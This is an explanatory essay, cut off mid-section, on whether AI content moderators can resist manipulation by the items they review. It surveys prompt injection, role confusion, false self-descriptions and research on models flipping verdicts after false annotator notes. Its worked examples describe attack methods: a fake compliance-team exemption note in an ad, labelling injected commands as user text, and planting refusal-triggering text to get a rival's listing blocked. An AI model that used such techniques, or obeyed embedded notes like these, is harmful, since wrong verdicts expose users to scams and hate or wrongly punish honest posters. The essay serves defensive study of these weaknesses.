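# Can an AI Moderator Be Made Immune to Manipulation by the Content It Reviews?

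## What an AI moderator does and what it means to manipulate it

Content moderation means reviewing what people post or submit to a service and filtering out what breaks its rules. For years, human reviewers did most of the difficult work, while software caught spam and known prohibited images. Companies now give much of this work to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, because they can check a post against a written rule and make a fair guess at what the poster meant. Similar systems screen job applications, rank bug reports and sort suspicious emails.

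An AI moderator is an AI system that reads content written by others and decides what happens to it. Systems that only sort or rank messages, called triage systems, also count as moderators. An item is a piece of content under review, such as a post, an advertisement, a CV or an email. A verdict is the moderator's decision to allow an item, block it or escalate it to a person, or the priority score it gives the item.

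An AI moderator has to read the content it reviews, and the people who wrote that content often care a great deal about the verdict. They can therefore use the content to try to influence the moderator. Some hide commands in the code of a web page, while others falsely state that the item is satire or already has approval. Whether anyone can build a moderator that such text cannot sway is disputed, and the answer depends a good deal on what "cannot" means.

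### One email's route to a verdict

Suppose an employee gets a suspicious email about an overdue invoice and presses the report button in Outlook. If the company runs the Phishing Triage Agent in Microsoft's Defender security suite, the report creates an alert, which starts the agent. A language model reads the email and works out what the sender seems to want. Other tools gather evidence that depends less on the sender's wording by opening attachments and links in a safe environment to see what happens, examining screenshots, and checking the email against Microsoft's threat data. The agent then classifies the report as a true positive (real phishing) or a false positive (a false alarm) and writes out its reasons.

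Part of the policy in this pipeline is also ordinary text. An analyst who disagrees with a verdict can write a correction, for instance that any email about employee benefits must come from one particular domain. If the analyst chooses to teach the agent this correction, the agent stores it as a lesson and applies it to similar emails later.

The agent closes reports it judges to be false alarms and leaves those it judges to be real threats open for an analyst to investigate, so analysts routinely review only the second group. According to Microsoft, more than 90% of reported emails in most organisations are false alarms, and much of the product's appeal is that analysts don't have to review them. If a phishing email gets the agent to classify it as a false alarm, its report is closed too, and an analyst can still look it up but has little reason to.

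Social platforms often use a slightly different arrangement. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) describes a tiered pipeline in which an automated moderator sorts content into safe and unsafe, and a person may review low-confidence cases. An attacker therefore does best by making the model confident in a wrong label, which avoids human review.

Several large services now work this way. Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* (April 2026) describes how the company uses its Gemini models to review ads. By the end of 2025, Google instantly reviewed most Responsive Search Ads, a text format it assembles from an advertiser's headlines, and blocked harmful content at submission. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people write the policies and make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts,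 while AI enforces the rules at scale. Meta's statement mentions only "more advanced AI systems", but Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the tools being tested are built on large language models. In the summer of 2026, heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, citing the Financial Times, reported that language models had already replaced half of all human review requests.

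Reddit leaves more of the choice to its volunteer moderators, who write the rules for their own communities. Its Rules Hub uses AI to judge whether a post violates the "intent" of a rule, and the volunteers decide whether a suspected violation waits for their review or disappears automatically. Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) reported that Reddit had tried the tool in over 700 communities by August 2026. A joke that one community welcomes may break another's rules, so this kind of moderator needs to be given the policy with every item.

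### What the model receives

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words represented as numbers. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes which tokens are likely to come next, adds one of them to the sequence, and repeats. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 372 studies, distinguishes this text generation from text classification, which assigns a text a label from a fixed set. A moderator built on a general-purpose language model usually classifies an item by reading it and then generating the verdict as tokens.

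Whoever deploys the model writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before everything else. For a moderator, it typically contains the policy, the permitted verdicts and the answer format. The item to be reviewed follows in the same stream of tokens, and models sometimes treat a sentence in the item as another instruction.

Prompt injection is text in untrusted content that makes a language model act against the instructions of whoever deployed it. Security researchers call it indirect prompt injection when the text is in something the model reads for its job, such as a web page it has to summarise. An AI moderator is always exposed to this risk because its job is to read untrusted content.

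### Manipulation, hijacking, evasion and honest error

Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has catalogued injections it found on live websites, and its *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) sorts them by the attacker's goal. Some attackers wanted to influence the model's judgement, so that a recruitment system would label a candidate extremely qualified, a business summary would include only the good reviews, or an ad checker would approve a scam. Others wanted the model to make a payment, destroy data or leak confidential information.

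Verdict manipulation means using an item's content to make the moderator give a wrong verdict, without taking over anything else. Action hijacking means getting the moderator to use its tools or access for the attacker's ends. Unit 42 rates manipulation of hiring systems as medium severity, moderation bypass as high and data destruction as critical. It ranks attacks by intent because defenders have little visibility into which injections work. It knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a deployed ad checker.

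Restricting a moderator's permissions limits what an attacker can do by hijacking it, but does much less to prevent manipulation. Microsoft recommends giving its triage agent only the permissions it needs to read emails and security data and manage alerts. An attacker who took control of the agent could not use those permissions to pay an invoice. But the agent closes alerts as part of its ordinary work, so a sender who wants it to mark a phishing email harmless doesn't need it to have any other permissions.

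A false self-description can manipulate a verdict without prompt injection. A self-description is any statement in an item about the item itself, its author or its status, such as "this is satire" or "already approved". A false one contains no command, but if the moderator treats it as true, the verdict is wrong even though the model follows its instructions exactly.

Plain evasion works differently. Someone who misspells a banned word hopes that the moderator will fail to recognise it. Yang and colleagues built a much more capable version, which uses layout and visual emphasis to keep a harmful message legible to people while automated systems miss it. With only three queries to the detector, over 86% of human readers recognised the harmful content, and detection rates stayed below 1% across thirteen widely deployed moderation systems. Nothing in these texts argues for a verdict. The moderator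 simply doesn't see the offending part, whereas a manipulated moderator may see it perfectly well and clear it anyway. A better reader, say one that looks at an image of the post as well as its text, should help against evasion. It may be no use at all against a lie that the moderator has read correctly. (Real attacks do mix the two, since a hidden command is often a disguised one.)

An AI moderator can also make mistakes when nobody is trying to fool it. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues co-chair the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, they warn that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that Meta employees complained to the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside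 English, and take down posts they should leave up. Meta answered that in its latest tests the AI made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations.

Meta's figures may well be right, but they are little evidence of how well a moderator resists manipulation. They are averages over a set of test items, while an attacker looks for an item the moderator gets wrong and submits that. Google's figure for 2025 has a related limit. Google reports catching over 99% of policy-violating ads before anyone saw them, but it can count only the violations it eventually notices, so the total leaves out any ad that fooled every check.

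Most of these examples concern bad items that get through, but manipulation can also get a good item blocked. Unit 42 lists page text written to trigger a model's safety filters so that an AI assistant refuses to process the page. Some site owners use this method to keep bots away from their own material. But many items also include text from other people, such as customer reviews on a product page or replies to a post. A rival who put similar text in a review on someone else's listing might get the listing blocked, and the honest seller would have to find out why.

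### What immunity would require

A moderator gives a verdict V(p, x) on an item x under a policy p. This verdict should depend only on facts relevant to the policy. If items x and x′ are alike in every such fact, then V(p, x) should equal V(p, x′), even if their wording differs. For example, adding a claim of prior approval to a scam advertisement should not change the verdict, because the advertisement is still the same scam and the platform's own records will show any real approval.

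A moderator should still consider what items claim. A policy against false medical promises, for example, applies only to claims. If a policy exempts satire, the moderator has to judge whether a post is satire, and posts labeled as satire quite often are. The label is therefore evidence, though it takes no effort to fake.

The requirement alone is too easy to meet. A moderator that answers "allow" to everything is useless, but no text can manipulate it because its verdict never changes. If users report 1,000 emails and 900 are harmless, close to the proportion that Microsoft gives, a triage system that calls every report a false alarm is immune to manipulation and right 90% of the time, but it clears all 100 phishing emails. A system that calls every report an attack is also immune and catches all 100, but it sends all 1,000 emails to the analysts. Microsoft estimates that manual triage takes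 up to 30 minutes per email, so this could create 500 hours of the work that the company bought the system to avoid. Any claim of immunity therefore needs to come with separate rates of wrongful clearance and wrongful blocking on ordinary items.

### The attacker's knowledge, tries and feedback

Any claim about how well a moderator resists manipulation has to specify who is attacking it. Security researchers do this with a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what he can do and what he sees in return. Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who has an ordinary user account and no access to the moderator's internals, training data or logic. He can change only the content he submits, and he sees whether the system calls it safe or unsafe, sometimes with a confidence score. This fairly limited access was enough to produce the results above.

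Attackers can usually learn the policy easily, because users have to know the rules to follow them. If the published rules exempt satire or news reporting, attackers also know to try falsely describing their content as one of these.

Repeated attempts can turn a small chance of success into a large one. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k. For q = 1% and k = 100, that is about 63%. An attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, therefore means little without knowing which attacks the testers used and how many tries they allowed. Assuming independence also favours the defender, because an adaptive attacker studies the particular defence and keeps changing the attack until it works, so later attempts tend to be better than early ones.

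A manipulator uses feedback to improve. Instant ad review protects the public, but it also lets a dishonest advertiser see whether a version passed. The sender of a phishing email normally gets no direct feedback on the triage verdict, although he could rehearse on a copy of the product if he can get one. Appeals can also provide feedback. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), the company may tell users why it took an enforcement action and may reassess the case if they provide more information. This is fair to people whom the system has wronged, but it also lets a dishonest user learn what failed and describe himself again. OpenAI reserves the right to act against misuse of the process.

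Platforms can make repeated attempts at manipulation harder. Google verifies advertisers' identities, considers account age and behaviour, and suspended 24.9 million accounts in 2025. These measures don't make the language model itself harder to manipulate, but an advertiser who loses a verified account with every failed attempt can't try hundreds of times.

Once a threat model is set, "reliably immune" can mean three different things. The strongest is a proof that no input in a stated class can wrongly change the verdict. Simple mechanisms can come close to this. OpenAI's methods include hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of known ones, so a caption cannot affect the match. However, the class is narrow. Hash-matching cannot assess a new file, and altering a known file may be enough to break the match, so the method resists persuasion but remains open to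 evasion.

A weaker meaning of immunity is that attacks of a certain kind succeed with at most some stated probability, such as once in a thousand attempts. Most published results take this form because testers can measure it for a language model. The bound holds for the attacks in the test and for others like them, but it may fail for new ones. Even a low success rate produces many errors at a platform's volume, since one success in a thousand attempts means a thousand wrong verdicts in a million.

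In the remaining, economic sense, a defence is good enough if an attack costs more than it earns. If a success is worth G to the attacker and each attempt costs c, attacking pays on average only when q × G is greater than c. If the success rate q is 1% and a scam ad brings in $500, the scam loses money on average once each attempt costs more than $5. The same moderator offers much less protection against someone who values a single success at $100,000, as a spy might, because attacking still pays until an attempt costs more than $1,000.

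### A notice addressed to AI agents

Unit 42's article is a good test item. It reproduces many malicious injections as examples, including the one from the scam advertisement, and an AI agent that reads it might act on them. The researchers therefore placed a notice near the top asking AI agents to "treat the content on this page as educational" and not to follow the commands below it.

The notice is true. The article is security research, so a moderator enforcing a policy against malicious pages should allow it. But the notice is also the page's description of itself, written as an instruction to any model that reads it, and a scam page could easily include the same words.

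A moderator should weigh the words by how much more often they appear on honest pages than on dishonest ones. If only security researchers write such notices, a notice is good evidence that the page is honest. Once moderators start to trust the notice, scammers have a reason to copy it, and it loses its value as evidence.

Whether the page is educational does matter under the policy, so the moderator has to judge that from evidence a scammer would find harder to copy than the notice, such as who runs the site, whether the text analyses the commands or merely contains them, and whether there is a "Buy Now" button further down. A moderator that met the goal for V would allow Unit 42's article even with the notice deleted, and would block the scam page even with the notice pasted in.

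## How a message can be mistaken for an instruction

To weigh the notice on Unit 42's page as evidence, a moderator has to attribute it to the page's author. Language models often confuse who wrote what. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, call this error role confusion, in which text from an untrusted source gains the authority of a trusted source because it resembles that source's text.

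### From policy and post to one sequence

For example, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes versions of its general-purpose gpt-oss models that have extra training in safety classification and apply whatever policy a developer supplies. The company's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* tells developers to put the policy in a "system message" and the content to classify in a "user message".

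Software then joins the two messages into one string. It puts the policy between markers that open and close the system message, does the same for the item in the user message, and ends with a marker that opens the model's reply. These markers, called role tags, show where each part of the string comes from. Besides system and user, many models have separate roles for their own replies (assistant), their private reasoning, and material that tools fetch, such as web pages. A tokenizer converts the whole string into tokens.

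The model processes this sequence in layers. In each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state, which depends on that token and the ones before it. The item can't change the policy's hidden states, because the policy comes first. But the model computes its verdict from the hidden state at the end of the sequence, which depends on both the policy and the item. If the developer has asked for a 0 (allowed) or a 1 (violation), any word in the item can make a 1 more or less likely. The model couldn't classify items if their words didn't affect the verdict.

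Developers train models to give system text priority over user text, and to treat tool output as information, never as orders. An attacker can't easily forge the tags. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that providers insert them automatically, and that if a user types an imitation, the model receives several ordinary tokens instead of the special one. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) likewise assumes that well-written software keeps each message within its own role.

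The tags are usually correct, but they are only tokens in the sequence. The model learned from examples how much weight to give them, and nothing in the computation stops a sentence in the user message from having the same effect as one in the system message. Further training can make this less likely but does not rule it out.

Chat models learn to treat user messages as requests to carry out, and gpt-oss-safeguard receives the post under review as a user message. Its extra training presumably weakens this tendency, but the user tag alone gives little protection. The guide's policy template also ends with a slot for the content, and a developer who fills it in puts the policy and the post in the same message, with no role tag between them.

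### What a database does differently

Databases once had a similar problem. Suppose a website looks up customers by pasting whatever a visitor types into a command in SQL, the standard database language. A visitor who types a piece of SQL instead of a name can change the command, an attack known as SQL injection. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the database a command with an empty slot and supplies the visitor's text separately as the value. The database compares that text with the stored names and never runs it.

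In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting the fix for SQL injection to work for language models. He points out that a database treats commands differently from values, but inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". He concludes that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, though this is an engineer's judgement about current models and not a proof.

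There is a further difference. A database can look up a name without understanding it, whereas a moderator has to understand a post to judge it. Nobody can put the item in a slot where its meaning has no effect, because the verdict depends on that meaning. The most a designer can ask is that the meaning should count only as evidence about the item, and a language model has no built-in mechanism to enforce this. (Even a parameterised query does nothing about a visitor who types someone else's name.)

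### Measuring the separation

Researchers had suspected for some time that prompt injection came from a missing boundary between instructions and data, but they had no standard way to measure it. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed one. They describe a model g as a function of an instruction s and some data d. They then add a short extra task t, once to the data and once to the instruction, and compare the results:

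sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, t + d), g(s + t, d) ) ]

D measures how much the two output distributions differ, and E is the average over many combinations of s, d and t. A model that joins its instruction and data scores zero, because it receives the same text both times. A model that never carries out tasks in its data should get a high score.

Nobody can compute this exactly for a real model, so Zverev and colleagues built a test called SEP with 9,160 examples. In one example, the model has to judge the sentiment of a paragraph about a dull product launch, and the paragraph also contains a question about what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the question instead of treating it as part of the paragraph. To calculate the practical score, they take the questions that the model answers when they are in the instruction and find the share that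 it leaves unanswered when they are in the data. For example, if a model answers 800 questions in the instruction and 600 of those in the data, its score is 200/800, or 25%.

With plain prompts, the nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2%, and GPT-4 scored 20.8%. A prompt that told GPT-4 which block was data raised its score to 95.3%, but it still answered hundreds of questions in the data. GPT-4 had helped write the test, which may have given it an advantage. Larger models did no better than smaller ones from the same family. Extra training raised the seven open models' average score to 95.5%, but the share of questions they answered in the instruction fell from 67.8% to 50.0%.

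Later models still do badly on this test. Chen and colleagues report attack success rates of 37.4% for GPT-4o, 52.6% for GPT-5, 76.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 74.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, even though they put the data in the tool role, which models should trust least. The rate for Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, was 98.9% without special defensive training. These rates are not directly comparable with the 2024 scores. Chen and colleagues tried six attack techniques, and *SecOPD* (2026), which follows their method, counts an example as a successful attack if any of the six works.

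The same models can look far safer on other tests. AgentDojo tests whether hidden instructions can make an AI agent misuse its tools, and these attacks succeeded in only 0.2% of cases against GPT-5 and 2.3% against Gemini 3 Pro. One likely reason is that the models have learned to recognise typical attacks. A request to steal data resembles the attacks used in their training, while a question about crows looks harmless, so the models answer it.

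SEP is also a limited guide to moderation, because a moderator that followed a stray instruction might still give the right verdict. GPT-4, for example, answered the question about crows and still correctly called the paragraph negative.

### Reading roles from hidden states

A low separation score doesn't explain why a model followed an instruction in its data. The model may have identified the text as data and followed it anyway, or it may have mistaken the text for an instruction. Ye and colleagues examined hidden states to find out which.

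Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of ordinary web text and put each one in turn inside the tags for system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. They ran the results through a model and trained a simple classifier, called a role probe, to predict from a token's hidden state which tags surrounded it. Since the words were identical in every version, the probe could learn only from the effect of the tags. It gives each token a probability for every role. They call the probability of the user role "Userness" and that of the tool role "Toolness".

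The researchers then tried the probe on text whose style and tags didn't match, starting with a conversation with the open model gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the probe assigned the model's private reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% when the researchers removed every tag and 85% when they put the whole conversation in user tags. In the latter case, the reasoning's Userness was only 2%. They had trained the probe only to detect tags, yet it responded to writing style. They conclude that the model represents being tagged as reasoning and sounding like reasoning in the same way.

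Ye and colleagues repeated the test with 200 real conversations and four open models. This time they moved the user's messages into tool tags, where an agent would find a command hidden in a web page.

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
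| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness fell by 3 to 12 percentage points in the tool tags. If the tags determined the role, it would have fallen to almost zero.

For the system role, a token's position seems to matter most. When Ye and colleagues inserted a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens into a sequence on gpt-oss-20b, its probability of being system text was about 5%, compared with nearly 100% for untagged text at the beginning. OpenAI's guide recommends policies of 400 to 600 tokens, so if moderators work the same way, the later rules in a policy may carry less of the system role's authority than the first few lines.

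A smaller experiment is closer to a moderator's setup. Ye and colleagues took 160 prompts in which the system message and the user message gave conflicting instructions, and used the probes to predict which one gpt-oss-20b would follow. The probes' predictions scored 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the number of tokens scored 0.59.

### A thousand attacks on an agent

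To see whether role confusion predicts successful attacks, Ye and colleagues asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b to fetch and summarise a web page. Each page was a Wikipedia article to which they had added a command to find a file of secret credentials and upload it. The command was always the same, but they wrote 212 versions of the text around it. Of these, 73 stated in plain words where the command came from, 42 copied chat formats from other models, 67 varied those formats, and 30 gave no sign of who was speaking.

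Across 1,000 trials, the attack success rate rose almost steadily with the Userness of the command, from 2% in the group of trials with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. The researchers could measure Userness before the agent wrote anything.

Simply stating that a command came from the user could be enough to raise its Userness. Of the 212 versions of the command, 24% attributed it to the user, and these filled the entire top 5% for Userness. *A Theory of Prompt Injection* reports that even a one-word label in front of the command had this effect. An attacker therefore doesn't need to forge a tag or imitate anyone's style, because attributing the text to the user shifts the model's hidden states towards the user role.

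The history of role tags may help explain why a model can mistake a message for an instruction. In 2020, GPT-3 users typed speaker labels by hand so that the model would answer a question instead of following it with another. This worked because the model had seen labelled dialogue in its training text. ChatGPT later turned the labels into tags that users couldn't edit, but models still learn from plenty of text with ordinary speaker labels.

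Ye and colleagues tested whether some versions were just better attacks whose high Userness was incidental. Userness predicted success even in a statistical model that accounted for the speaker each version declared. An increase of ten percentage points in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. This is still a correlation, because they changed the wording and measured its effects on both Userness and success.

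Ye and colleagues also devised an attack that imitates a model's private reasoning. It succeeded about 60% of the time against leading models from late 2025, though most leading closed models can now resist it.

### Where role confusion falls short as an explanation

Later work supports the link but suggests role confusion is only part of the explanation. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted the probes to two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. Their attacks included a support ticket containing a note to the AI processing it. They measured how strongly the injected text registered as system text, then tested how well this measure distinguished attacks from harmless inputs. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, it scored 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma for successful attacks, and 0.63 and 0.76 for failed ones.

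A better signal was how far the model's attention, the operation by which it draws information from earlier tokens, had shifted away from the original task. This measure scored 0.95 and 0.89 for successful attacks. Gupta and Tembey also cite a study of 634 steps in which an older model, Qwen3-8B, encountered an injection that a probe detected. In 47% of those steps, the model explicitly recognised the risk but still failed to take defensive action, so better recognition of roles would not have been enough in those cases.

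Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, found that models can distinguish instructions from data quite well when nobody is trying to deceive them. They gave models the same short command, such as a sum to calculate, and asked them either to carry it out or to summarise it as a note. Using the hidden states of Qwen-2.5-7B, a probe identified which request the model had received with a score of 0.92. Predictions based on surface features such as length and punctuation were no better than chance.

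This seems to contradict Ye and colleagues' statement that "the boundary does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's hidden states. But Yu and colleagues' prompts made the role of the command clear, while an attacker tries to obscure it, so a model could handle those prompts correctly and still fail under attack.

Yu and colleagues also found that a model's hidden state may contain the correct role of a text, as instruction or data, without the model using it. They altered the part of the hidden state that separates instructions from data and checked whether the model chose a different tool. Changes in layers 8 to 16 never affected the choice, although the probe could already identify the text's role there. Changes in layers 18 to 22 reversed the choice in 82% to 98% of cases.

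### A note from the compliance team

Suppose a platform bans ads that promise medical cures, and someone submits an ad claiming that a herbal tea cures diabetes. The platform's compliance team has never seen the ad, but the advertiser adds a paragraph below the sales text in the team's official style. In it, the advertiser claims that the team has exempted the ad and that the reviewing system should record it as allowed.

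The tags correctly place the policy in the system message and the whole ad, including the note, in the user message. If the model relied on them, it would treat the note as something the advertiser wrote, and probably as a reason for suspicion. Role confusion predicts that the model may instead treat the note as text from someone entitled to direct the review. The more strongly it does, the more likely a wrong verdict is. Role confusion also predicts that the same request, for the same tea with the same false promise, may fail if it is written in the advertiser's usual sales voice.

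It is less clear whether the model would mistake the note for system text or for a user request. The results on position suggest that a model like gpt-oss-20b is unlikely to mistake a note for system text if the note comes after hundreds of tokens of policy. It could more easily mistake the note for a user request, especially as gpt-oss-safeguard already receives the ad in the user role. But on the newer models that Gupta and Tembey tested, successful injections looked more like system text than failed ones did.

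The platform could add a rule that its staff never communicate through ads. This would probably help, much as the explicit prompt helped GPT-4 on SEP. But the rule would be more text for the model to weigh against the note, and the model could still follow the note.

The note might also work as a false description of the ad, if the model attributes it to the advertiser but accepts it as true. A tester could separate these explanations by submitting the ad once with only the claim of an exemption and once with only the instruction to record it as allowed. If the instruction alone changes the verdict, the moderator is following instructions in the ad. If the claim alone changes it, the moderator is accepting the advertiser's word, and clearer role tags won't solve that problem.

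### From agents to verdicts

Ye and colleagues did not run this kind of test on a moderator. They probed four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). All 1,000 agent attacks used the smallest, gpt-oss-20b. Role probes need access to a model's hidden states, so outside researchers can't use them on closed models such as the Gemini models that review Google's ads. The gpt-oss-safeguard models are more promising because they come from the same family as two of the four probed models. But the study did not probe them, and their extra training may have changed how they treat text in the user role.

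The attacker's task is different too. The attacker had to make the agent go beyond its summary and upload secret credentials, which is conspicuous. With a moderator, the attacker only has to change a 1 to a 0. Both are normal outputs, and a slight influence may be enough to change the result for a borderline item. However, a moderator has a much narrower job than an agent. Training on many classification examples may teach it to ignore requests in items, and an obvious violation gives it strong evidence against any claim in a note.

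The figures don't show which of these differences matters more, so the rates of 2% and 70% are not estimates for moderators. The gap between SEP and AgentDojo is still a reason for concern. Models that nearly always resisted AgentDojo's hidden attacks often answered SEP's harmless questions, and a polite request to mark an ad as allowed looks more like a question about crows than an attempt to steal a file.

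## False claims that contain no instruction

If the herbal tea ad contained only the claim of an exemption, without the request to record it as allowed, a moderator with a perfect score on SEP would correctly attribute the claim to the advertiser. But it could still treat the claim as true.

Many lies can manipulate a model without giving it an instruction. Someone posts a racist slogan and falsely adds that he is quoting it to condemn it. A care home that wants to hide neglect writes to a clinic that "the patient is stable", and the clinic's triage system moves the message down the queue. A phisher begins an email by claiming to be from the bank's fraud team. Role confusion can make such a claim more persuasive, but the lie can work without it if the model treats the claim as plausible and relevant.

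Two people can post the same slogan with the same caption, one sincerely and the other using the caption as cover. Even a moderator that reads perfectly has no basis for treating the posts differently if it sees only the text. If the policy depends on what each person meant, the same verdict will be wrong for one of them.

### Rules that depend on intent

A moderator that disregarded all self-descriptions couldn't enforce the rules that platforms actually have. Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy bans slurs on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, but makes exceptions for people who repeat hateful speech to condemn or report on it, and for people who use a slur "self-referentially or in an empowering way". These exceptions apply "where the speaker's intention is clear"; if it is unclear, Meta "may remove content". Another exception allows satire if the poster satirises the offending elements or attributes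 them to someone else "in order to mock or criticise them".

YouTube has a similar exception for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic material. Google's *Transparency Report* says of YouTube's hate speech enforcement that "we consider the purpose of the video". YouTube first checks whether the content breaks a rule, then decides on exceptions case by case, and it warns creators that adding context doesn't guarantee one. YouTube's *A look at how we treat educational, documentary, scientific, and artistic content* rules out an automatic exception for videos presented as news.

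One of Meta's cases shows what happens when a moderator gives context too little weight. Meta removed a comment that included one statement denying the Armenian genocide and another calling its victims terrorists who had earned their fate. A majority of the Oversight Board found that the comment condemned hatred or raised awareness of it, and the Board reversed the decision. According to Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals*, the Board recommended in 2021 that users be able to state in an appeal that an exception, such as satire, applies. Meta agreed and introduced a feature for adding context, so its appeals process now invites users to describe their own posts. In *Comment related to Armenian people and the Armenian Genocide*, Meta also promised to give a framework for assessing satire to its regional and escalation teams, which handle a small number of difficult cases. It was still considering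 how to apply such a review at scale, where an AI moderator does most of its work.

### A false second opinion

In *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how easily a false claim can make a model change a correct verdict. They took posts from two research collections, the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and the Implicit Hate Corpus, and sorted them into hateful and normal using the collections' existing labels. A model judged each post, then received it again with its own verdict and a note saying that a trained human annotator, whom the researchers had invented, had reached the opposite conclusion.

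They wrote the note in four versions. One simply gave the annotator's label, another added a reason specific to the post, another added a general rule for telling hateful posts from normal ones, and the last combined the reason and the rule. The rules include phrases such as "do not classify", so they are partly instructions. The version with only a reason is a better test of deception by claims alone. These were its effects on SBIC, as percentages of posts that each model judged correctly:

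| Model | Hateful posts, first verdict | Hateful posts, after the note | Normal posts, first verdict | Normal posts, after the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.7% | 67.6% | 90.1% | 74.9% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 89.3% | 81.5% | 80.2% | 39.8% |
| Claude-4.5 | 82.5% | 60.0% | 88.7% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.2% | 49.2% | 66.6% | 9.9% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 65.0% | 62.2% | 91.5% | 31.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.1% | 2.9% | 70.9% | 9.3% |

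Some models were misled even when the note gave no reason for its claim. When it gave only the annotator's label, Claude-4.5's overall accuracy on SBIC fell from 85.6% to 41.8%, while GPT-5.1's fell only from 83.9% to 80.5%. The two had started almost equally accurate, so a moderator's ordinary test scores may reveal very little about how it responds to a false claim.

For the open models, Lu and colleagues also counted how many initially correct verdicts flipped. Across Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E4B and all four versions of the note, an average of 20.5% of correct "hateful" verdicts on SBIC became "normal", and 57.0% of correct "normal" verdicts became "hateful". On the Implicit Hate Corpus, the averages were 13.9% and 67.3%. These two models were much easier to manipulate into condemning a harmless post than into clearing a hateful one. Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern. On SBIC, the note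 with a reason flipped 97.3% of its correct "hateful" verdicts and 86.4% of its correct "normal" ones.

The models were just as responsive to honest notes. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on SBIC rose from 75.9% to 94.6% when the annotator gave a reason for the correct label, and fell to 29.5% when the reason supported the wrong one. A company that teaches its moderator to ignore reviewers would therefore lose real corrections along with the false ones.

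Telling the model to set the annotator's opinion aside raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy after the combined note from 22.3% to 44.3%, and Gemma4-E4B's only from 47.3% to 49.6%. Extra training on examples of such notes raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy under the same attack to 84.6%. But every note in the attack is false, so a model could do well by learning to disregard annotators altogether.

The experiment resembles an appeal more than a first reading, because the note arrives after a verdict. The model also has some reason to defer to a trained colleague, whereas a user who appeals usually speaks only for himself. The percentages therefore don't show how often a caption such as "shared to condemn" would work on a new post. They suggest that an appeals system should not let users write in the voice of a reviewer, and that each further round is a risk. After a false note, even a neutral request to reconsider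 lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy by another 9% to 14%.

Some of the reversals may also be reasonable. One post in the Implicit Hate Corpus carries the label "hateful" although its author only hopes that everything goes well at Berkeley that day, and a model could hardly know why without being told. These are not the latest models either, and newer ones may hold up better. Greater size alone did not help within the Qwen3.5 family, where accuracy on SBIC rose from 64.8% to 78.8% between the smallest and largest models tested, but accuracy after the combined note fell from 42.6% to 19.6%. (The smallest model's advantage came largely from calling almost everything hateful.)

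### What a free claim is worth

If models give too much weight to the claims they read, it would help to know how much weight those claims deserve. Economists have a theory of this for what they call cheap talk, meaning messages that affect the sender and the listener only through how the listener responds.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who knows something and a receiver who must act on it in a way that affects them both. In every equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, the messages become more informative as the two sides' preferences become more alike.

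A bug report makes a convenient example. Let its true severity be any number from 0 to 1, all equally likely. The security team wants to assign the true severity, while the reporter wants a score that is higher by b, and each side's loss is the square of the distance from its preferred score. A formula given by Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, from a course at MIT, shows where the reporter can credibly draw a line between "minor" and "serious":

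cut-off = 1/2 − 2b

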